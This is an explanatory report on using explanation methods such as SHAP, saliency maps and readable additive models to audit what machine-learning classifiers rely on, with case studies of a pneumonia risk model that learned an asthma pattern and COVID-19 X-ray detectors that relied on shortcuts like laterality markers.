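# Using explanations to check what AI decisions rest on when the inputs are poorly understood or too many to test

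## Why good test results do not show what a model's decisions rest on

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that studies ways to show people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Most such systems are built with machine learning. A developer collects examples with known answers, such as X-rays that doctors have marked as pneumonia or no pneumonia, instead of writing rules. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those answers. The properties of an input that the model can use, such as a pixel's brightness or an applicant's income, are called features. The finished model can be very accurate and still opaque. A large neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why one patient was rated high risk and another was not.

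Developers mostly judge a model by a held-out test. They set aside part of the data before training, run the finished model on that part and count the errors. The score measures how often the model is right on data from that source. It does not measure the model's criteria, meaning the features or combinations of features that its output depends on. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates the "what" of a problem, predicting the right label, from the "how", the set of cues a system uses to get there. Explanation methods are attempts to recover the "how". In this report, an auditor is anyone who uses them to check a model's criteria, whether that person works for the developer, a regulator or neither.

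Auditors most need such a check when people lack a good account of which features should matter, or when people know well enough what should matter but there are too many possible inputs to test.

### Unknown criteria and untestable inputs

People often turn to machine learning because they cannot write the rules themselves. *Explainability*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, gives the example of an artificial nose, which opaque models can help engineers to build although science has no good account of how humans or animals smell things. In an interview with Xu (2021), in *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem*, Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at the same university, distinguished tasks that people do well but slowly, such as labelling photographs, from tasks that people do badly, such as predicting who will be unemployed for a long time.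 People can see that the label "dog" is wrong for a photograph of a cat, but they cannot tell by looking at a job-seeker's file that a forecast is wrong.

Such a case can be difficult even when there are few inputs. A form with ten yes-or-no questions allows only 1,024 sets of answers, and a developer could run a model on all of them in moments. The developer would then have every prediction but would still lack a standard for judging what those predictions rest on.

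In driving, by contrast, people know that pedestrians and red lights matter and that the colour of the houses does not, but they cannot list all the scenes a car will meet. Even a small greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition networks, has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel takes one of 256 levels, there are 256 to the power 50,176 possible images, or about 10 to the power 120,836. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera would record, so this figure is a very loose upper limit, but the remaining images still far outnumber those in any test set.

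Statistics offers a partial way round this, because a sample can bound an error rate. If a model errs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. So 3,000 tests without an error show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same source and in the same way as the test inputs, so it does not cover images from a new scanner or roads in another country.

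For rare disasters even a valid bound is expensive. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show by driving alone that they are as safe as people. With a required confidence C and a required probability R of getting through any one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

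American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. A bigger fleet could cover these distances in fewer years, but miles driven before a software change may no longer count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not supply enough evidence on deaths and injuries, and that developers would need other methods as well.

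Medical imaging often has both difficulties, because there are too many images to test and, for some outcomes, doctors cannot name the signs a model should use.

### How a shortcut passes a held-out test

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no sound connection to the task. Suppose a metal tag appears on the X-rays of 95 per cent of sick patients and 5 per cent of healthy ones, perhaps because the ward that treats most of the sick uses its own marker. A model that outputs "sick" when the tag is present and "healthy" when it is absent is right about 95 per cent of each group, so it scores 95 per cent whatever the mix of patients. It scores the same on the held-out test images, because they come from the same hospital and carry tags in the same pattern.

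Now suppose that a rival model ignores the tag, relies on the lungs and is right 90 per cent of the time. It scores lower than the first model on the held-out test, so a developer choosing by test score would reject it. But at a hospital where half the sick and half the healthy carry a tag, the first model's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, no better than chance, while the rival's may well stay near 90.

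*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital alone was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well.

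In a toy experiment from the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout very well, but when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: going by shape, going by position, or counting the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures with the same layout can show which of these rules the network uses. Shape is the intended rule only because people expect it to be, and Geirhos and colleagues add that for complex problems, people mostly cannot write down the intended rule.

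Mucsányi and colleagues argue in terms of probability that ordinary training data cannot guarantee that anyone can recover the right cue, because the data contain only inputs and labels, with no record of which cue should link them. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the problem. Cows usually stand on grass, so even a very large collection of cow photographs will mostly show grass as well.

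An external test, which uses data from a different source such as another hospital, catches any shortcut that fails on the new data but misses shortcuts that work on both sources. To design a test that breaks a particular pattern, someone must first suspect that pattern. The experimenters could move the stars and moons because they had placed them. An auditor who does not know what to vary has reason to look directly for the criterion the model uses.

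### The incompleteness argument

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known argument for why explanation is needed. Developers can optimise what they can measure, above all accuracy. They also want a system to be safe and not to discriminate, but they often cannot express those aims as complete formulas. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. Better optimisation and more careful scoring cannot solve this problem, because both rely on the same incomplete formal statement of what developers want. If people can see the system's reasoning, they can compare it with the aims they could not fully specify.

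Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers may be unsure where a tracked missile is, but they can quantify that uncertainty and calculate with it. Incompleteness leaves a bias of unknown size. Their examples of incompleteness cover both situations described above. One is safety, where a system is too complex for anyone to list every way it could fail. Another is scientific understanding, where a researcher wants knowledge but cannot specify in advance what it will look like. A third is a system that optimises a stand-in for the real goal, such as a clinical model that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.

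They do not apply the claim to every system. They say that advertising servers, machines that sort post by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system can be trusted. The second reason is of little help with a new system, which has no such record.

Critics have objected more to explanations as a remedy than to the claim that good test results do not show what a model's decisions rest on. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) objected that researchers used "interpretability" as a technical term although it had no agreed meaning. In Xu's article, both Ghani and Zachary Lipton, who runs a machine-learning laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, reject explanation as a way of finding bias, arguing that the reason for one output does not show whether the model as a whole treats groups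 differently. Some opponents of a legal right to explanation would rather monitor results over time and correct the model when they drift. Monitoring is the more direct method where outcomes are known and errors can be counted for each group, but it finds a fault only after it has affected someone, and only on inputs that have occurred. Bryan Routledge, who teaches finance at Carnegie Mellon, adds that monitoring does not tell an applicant why the bank refused her loan.

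### An argument with two links

If an explanation describes a criterion for a model's decisions and someone judges that criterion reasonable, an auditor can conclude that the model deserves some trust on untested inputs. This conclusion depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model does, and on someone being able to judge the criterion.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which only means that an explanation seems sensible to a person. A coloured overlay that highlights the lungs will look right to a radiologist even if the model used the tag in the corner. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence", and warn that most current methods do not guarantee correctness. They suggest comparing the results of several methods, but concede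 that even full agreement would not prove the explanation correct. Lipton is harsher, telling Xu that researchers can make small changes to a model that leave its results the same but drastically alter the explanations. He concludes that these were never explanations in the first place.

A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. A bank's explanation might correctly show that income counted against an applicant but omit that her sex did too. For this reason, Fresz and colleagues say that an auditor who wants to reject decisions based on sensitive attributes needs an explanation that is complete as well as correct.

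Ghani objects that people use predictive models for tasks they cannot do well themselves, so they lack the understanding to tell whether a model's explanation is correct. If they had that understanding, he says, they would not need the computer. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out using explanations to check models in the very domains where tests help least. But recognising a bad criterion takes less knowledge than confirming a good one, as an example from Ghani illustrates. If an explanation showed that a medical model gave heavy weight to the day of the week patients were admitted when predicting how they would fare, someone who could never make the prediction unaided would still know to be suspicious.

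German company law already requires a check of this kind for human advice. In its 2011 ISION judgment, the Federal Supreme Court held that directors who rely on an outside expert must carry out a careful plausibility check of the advice. Some legal scholars think that comparing an AI system's recommendation with market knowledge and experience would satisfy this duty. Fresz and colleagues disagree. They argue that directors must examine the advice itself for false assumptions, missing information and contradictions that a layperson could spot, which they cannot do if the output is opaque. They also accept that directors will have to judge an explanation mostly by what they already know.

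The two situations make different steps of the check difficult. When there are too many inputs to test, as with a driving system, people can usually judge the explanations, since most adults can tell that a billboard is a bad reason to brake. But explanations of individual decisions cover only those decisions. An auditor who has inspected 3,000 of them has still seen only a sample, with the same limits as 3,000 tests, and needs an account of the model's general behaviour to go further. When people do not know which features ought to matter, an expert may have nothing to compare even a perfectly faithful explanation to.

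### Four meanings of "reasonable"

Judges can also disagree because they mean different things by a "reasonable" criterion. One meaning is that the criterion agrees with expert knowledge. This is the easiest meaning to apply, since it takes only some of a doctor's or an engineer's time. But it rules out criteria that experts don't yet know, such as a valid sign that no doctor has noticed. This matters because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, users of medical and safety-critical systems may want something better than human performance.

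It may mean that the criterion is causally connected to the outcome. Pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray, for example, but no disease causes a hospital's tag to appear there. Identifying causes requires evidence from outside the model. Most explanation methods give non-causal accounts, as Fresz and colleagues note, so a high score for a feature isn't evidence that changing the feature in the world would change what happens to the patient.

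A criterion may also be reasonable in the sense that it holds in new settings. Causal cues and robust cues tend to go together, and Mucsányi and colleagues treat them as a single category, but a cue can be robust without being causal. A falling barometer, for example, precedes storms in many places but causes none of them. An external test is the natural way to check whether a criterion holds in new settings, at least for the settings it samples.

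Finally, the law may determine what a decision can rest on. An applicant's sex might predict defaults in every city, yet the law could still forbid a lender to use it. A model's accuracy does not show whether that use is legal, and a doctor or statistician cannot decide it either. Regulators such as financial supervisors complicate matters further by defining explainability in their own ways.

Ghani's weekday example shows how the meanings differ. If patients admitted at weekends fare worse because fewer staff are on duty, the day of admission is causally connected to the outcome, and the pattern may hold at many hospitals. Most doctors would still object to a model that gave the day much weight in deciding who gets a bed. As Ghani suggests, the sensible response may be to investigate the hospital.

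### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its criteria directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) surveys the main families, including small decision trees, scoring systems that add up points, and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. *Explainability* describes a scorecard that researchers trained to predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again. It uses only age, the number of earlier arrests and whether one of those was for a misdemeanour, so anyone reading it can see that it does not use race or sex. A 26-year-old woman with three earlier arrests, one for a misdemeanour, gets one point, which is too few for a prediction of re-arrest; at 23 she would have had enough. The scorecard was about as accurate as commercial tools, though simple models do not match complex ones on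 every problem. Because the model is its own explanation, the explanation is faithful, but a person can read the age limits without knowing whether they are right.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's decisions that a separate method produces after training. It can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's general behaviour. One global method fits a simple surrogate model to the opaque model's outputs so that people can examine the surrogate instead. The surrogate can mislead them. For example, it may use a prisoner's sex when the original model never did, because sex is correlated with something the original used. Another global method, feature importance, shuffles one feature's values across all cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

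Feature attribution scores each part of a single input for its contribution to the output. For a rejected loan application, it might show that a short time in the current job counted most against the applicant and that an income of €75,000 counted most in favour. LIME, a widely used method, gets these scores by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's outputs for inputs close to the original.

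SHAP, the other widely used method, rests on the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which the features could be added. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the output when the model has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

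Take a model that estimates the risk of default from income and postcode. Its output is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with income only, 0.20 with postcode only and 0.60 with both. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Added by income | Added by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
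| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.10 and 0.60. On their own, the features add 0.20 and 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when the model has both, and the formula splits it equally between them. An auditor who sees only the final scores cannot tell that postcode matters much more in combination with income than alone. The method also has two practical problems. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so software usually has to estimate or take shortcuts in the calculation. And most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the method fills the gap with values from other cases, which can produce applicants who could not exist.

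For images, developers display feature attribution as a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the regions that contributed most to the output. Some methods make the map by blacking out one patch at a time and recording how the output changes. Lipton objects that a photograph with a black square is unlike any natural photograph, so the change may reflect the model's response to the square. A map also doesn't show what the model used within a highlighted region. If the lungs are highlighted, the model could have used a shadow, the texture of the film or the edge of a rib. To test whether saliency maps reveal unsuspected shortcuts, researchers plant shortcuts for the maps to find.

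A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would change the model's decision. For example, it might tell a rejected loan applicant that they would have got the loan with at least five years in their job. Applicants can act on this, and the lender does not have to disclose how the model works. But it is weak evidence for an auditor, because it identifies one change that would have been enough and shows little about what else the decision depended on.

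Training-data explanations identify the past cases that most influenced a decision, such as similar applicants who defaulted. They help trace an error to its source, but the auditor still has to work out how the cases are similar, and the explanations can expose other people's records.

A concept-based explanation measures how much a model's output depends on an idea the auditor has named, such as "stripes" in a model that recognises zebras. Experts already think in such terms, so they can judge the model's criterion more easily than they could from a list of pixel scores. But the auditor has to choose the concept beforehand, so the method cannot reveal that a model relies on something nobody thought to name.

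## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana (2017) explained in a talk that hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and instructions to call if they felt no better. The aim was to save money and to protect patients with weak immune systems, for whom hospitals are dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described that study and applied a newer kind of model to its data.

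Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original study. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

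The researchers also trained a system that produced if-then rules, which was less accurate but which people could read. One rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

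The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the neural network without that feature, but they rejected the network because they did not know what other problems it had. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have noticed. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it, so they accepted the model's lower accuracy.

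Nobody had found the asthma pattern inside the network. Caruana and colleagues infer that the network had learned it, because the rule system had learned it from the patients' records. The readable model therefore served as a check on the data and gave the researchers a reason to distrust any other model trained on the same data.

### Reading and editing the curves

The newer model is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. Its formula is

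g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much feature j adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and a doctor can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

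Caruana and colleagues had records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The records covered 46 features, including age, blood tests and findings from chest X-rays. The training procedure first fits the single-feature curves, using many small decision trees, and then searches for pairs of features that explain what the curves miss. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model can be shown in 56 graphs.

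The age curve, measured in log odds, is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A baseline risk of 10 per cent is −2.2 in log odds. If a patient's other terms add nothing, being 40 brings the total to −2.47, a risk of about 8 per cent, and being 86 brings it to −1.85, a risk of about 14 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises a 10 per cent risk to at least 23 per cent.

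The GA2M learned the asthma pattern again. Since every term averages zero across the training patients, a doctor can delete the asthma graph without raising or lowering predictions overall. But deleting it only makes asthma neutral, and asthmatics who stay at home are at much higher risk. The doctor can instead redraw the graph so that asthma adds points. Few asthmatics in the records went without intensive treatment, so the records are little help in choosing how many points to add, and the doctor has to rely on medical judgement.

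The paper compares five kinds of model by AUC. Its second task was to predict which discharged patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The training data covered 195,901 patients, with 3,956 features.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
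| LogitBoost (decision trees added in sequence) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the old network's lead over logistic regression on these pneumonia data at about 0.02, which would make it roughly level with the GA2M. Models score higher on the pneumonia task if they learn the asthma pattern, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the GA2M's score but make the model safer to use.

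### Right in the data, wrong for the decision

Unlike a shortcut such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, asthma did affect what happened to these patients, because it changed how they were treated. Testing the model at a second hospital would have missed the problem if that hospital also sent its asthmatics to intensive care. A manager forecasting deaths under the usual care could reasonably treat asthmatics as low risk. But the rule is unsuitable for deciding who gets that care, because a hospital that followed it would withhold the treatment that made asthmatics' risk low. An auditor who knew the model thoroughly but not its intended use could have approved the rule.

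The rule was also easy to reject because doctors already knew that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. Other graphs in the GA2M were harder to judge. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but say that someone would have to investigate before editing the terms. The researchers in the earlier study had not noticed either pattern.

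The heart-rate graph is oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero, the value recorded for 91 per cent of patients. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first, and doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but either jump could be an accident of the data. The graphs show exactly how the model uses age but not why age matters, and they would change if the researchers retrained the model with different features. The paper reports no trial of a corrected model on patients, so the case for the correction rests on medical reasoning.

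Reading every graph also becomes impractical as models grow. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues discuss only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. Those explanations are faithful to the model, but they would not show a dangerous term that affects only other patients.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should use inherently interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, and some financial supervisors share this preference. Her main reason is that post hoc explanations are not fully faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a readable copy that could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and if it agrees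 with the model on 90 per cent of them, a user cannot tell whether the case at hand is among the other 10 per cent.

Rudin also describes a real case in which a surrogate model may have pointed to the wrong criterion. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and alleged that the tool depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. This objection is strongest against surrogate models. An auditor looking for one bad criterion needs a correct account of only the relevant part of the model, rather than a complete copy.

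Rudin also raises the problem of data-entry errors in COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them independently, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one mistake. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. They could see the omission at once in a readable model.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct faults in the data.

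Recent evidence supports her on some data but not on others. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. On their main set of features, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a current form of GA2M, had an AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best model and 0.841 for logistic regression. The survey data therefore had little complex structure that an opaque model could use to improve its predictions.

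The gap is wider across a broad range of tables. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess that measures how often one method beats another. In its first results, a tuned EBM scored 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard from October 2026, with the EBM at 1,254, LightGBM at 1,411 and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, at 1,957. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, which means it was trained in advance to handle tables it has not seen. The average shortfall from the best method on each dataset was 20.6 per cent for the EBM, 17.1 for LightGBM and 4.4 for Kumo-Tabular. The EBM is therefore fairly close to the boosted trees that banks and hospitals have used for years, but well behind the newest models. These rankings use fixed datasets, so they don't measure any gain from reading a model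 and cleaning its data, as Rudin did in New York.

Additive models lose the most accuracy where three or more features matter in combination, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). There is also no single readable model to use by default. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently the best at sorting cases into two classes, as the pneumonia task requires.

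All these comparisons use tables, where each column already means something. The pneumonia data included X-ray findings such as a collapsed lung, but somebody had read the X-rays and entered the findings. A GA2M trained on the raw image would have a curve for the brightness of each pixel. No doctor could judge these curves, because a shadow may fall on different pixels in each patient. Text has the same problem. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites several image-recognition networks with readable parts that lost no accuracy, and recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible". Most auditors of image models still depend on post hoc methods.

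### Whether people notice the mistakes

The heart attack survey also offers some evidence of what reading a model adds. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted errors for each sex and found that, with one cut-off for everyone, the EBM caught 89.0 per cent of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4 per cent of women's. The graphs then helped explain the gap by showing that sex interacted with age, general health and smoking in the model. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 percentage points, because other features partly stood in for sex. Deleting the asthma term from the pneumonia model could fall short in the same way if wheezing or chronic lung disease carries some of the same pattern.

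The researchers reduced the gap to 1.0 point by also adjusting the baseline for each sex. But using separate cut-offs for men and women reduced it to 1.1 points in an opaque boosted-tree model, without anyone having to read the model.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a readable model helps people catch its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could cause a difference between groups. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly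 overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5), even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights corrected the inflated price less than people who could not (p = 0.003). This last result held in the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

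In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimate before seeing the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again did worse when there was no warning, but with the warning there was no significant difference between the groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing how unusual the apartment was.

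Doctors reading risk curves might do better, because the participants were not property experts and the experiments covered a single task with one simple kind of model. The participants were also asked to price one apartment after another, not to look for faults in the model as an auditor would. The researchers, who did look for faults, could easily see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used that flaw to design the apartment that misled the participants.

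## COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals were short of laboratory tests, and researchers trained neural networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays instead. Several teams reported very high accuracy. Unlike the pneumonia risk model, these networks had no curves to read, so an auditor needed post hoc methods. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington audited such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

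Radiologists could judge most of the criteria that such a network might use. They know that COVID-19 pneumonia tends to make both lungs look cloudier on an X-ray, and that the lettering in the corner of the image has nothing to do with the disease. But it was hard to find out which of these the networks relied on.

### Positive and negative images from different sources

Because the disease was new, developers often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues call this close to the worst case, because any consistent difference between the sources, such as lettering style or cropping, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

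They reproduced the practice by building a dataset from two sources. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from 30,805 patients at a single American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The 408 positive X-rays, from 262 patients, came from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites. A network that labelled every image negative would have been right 99.6 per cent of the time, so the team reported AUC instead of accuracy.

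They also assembled a dataset that they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. All its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, and one research team had published them. Even so, the 96,270 negative images came from one hospital, while the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals and a later period.

The main model was DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network that several published detectors had also used. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that developers had shared instructions for building their detectors instead of the trained networks. The same instructions can produce different networks because training is partly random. The team built and audited hundreds of networks. The results therefore apply to detectors built by the published methods, and only indirectly to the published detectors.

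DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the mixed-source images reached an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images had a similar drop, from 0.995 on held-out Spanish images to 0.70 on the mixed-source ones.

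The team considered other reasons for the drop. Large networks might be especially prone to learning shortcuts, so the team also tried a smaller network and a logistic regression, but both had the same problem. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently. Pictures in scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have clear lungs. The gap remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

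*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) had already measured this kind of shortcut for ordinary pneumonia. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on held-out images from both, and 0.815 on images from a third. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system scored 0.861 on the held-out images from the first two systems.

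### What the saliency maps highlighted

The drop in AUC showed that the networks had learned something that did not carry over to new hospitals, but not what it was. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients. The score of pixel i in an X-ray x is

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

f is the network's output and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. The reference image x′ is a random negative X-ray from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the method blends the two images. The derivative measures how quickly the output changes as the pixel gets brighter, and E is the average over many reference images and blends. Suppose one pixel raises the output by 2 for each unit of brightness, whatever the rest of the image looks like. If its brightness is 1 in this X-ray and averages 0.1 across the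 reference images, its score is 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, so the networks may have used real signs of disease. But the maps also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show the left or right side of the body. These markers looked different in the positive and negative collections. Other maps highlighted arrows and notes, which appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images. In one positive X-ray the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists do not routinely look at the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the edges of the image to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these regions mattered because patients stood or sat differently in the two collections.

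Saliency maps expose some shortcuts better than others. A map can highlight a letter, which anyone can see is not part of the patient, but it has no particular place to highlight when the shortcut is a difference in contrast or sharpness, because that affects the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes separate networks trained to detect such differences in COVID-19 datasets, including the source of the Spanish positives.

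### Images altered by a generative network

The team's other method was to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and see what changed. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Their version, CycleGAN, trains two image-producing networks together. G makes a negative image x look positive, and F makes a positive image y look negative. To stop them from inventing a different patient, training penalises the difference between an image and the result of converting it there and back:

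L = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The double bars stand for the total difference in brightness over all pixels.

To make an image look positive, the GAN made both lungs cloudier, much as a radiologist would expect. It also often added or removed markers and notes, and changed the brightness of the image's borders. The borders again suggested differences in how patients were positioned.

CycleGAN learned from the two collections of X-rays without using the detectors, so its changes show only how the collections differ. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the altered images through the detectors, which reliably switched to the opposite diagnosis. The researchers concluded that CycleGAN had altered most of the features the detectors used. But an altered image could have both cloudier lungs and a new marker, and the switch does not show how much each contributed.

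### Edits by hand

The researchers edited single features to separate these effects and measured the change in the network's output in log odds. In one example, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37. The predicted probability for that image was still 98.7 per cent, so the network must have been using its other features as well.

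Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did.

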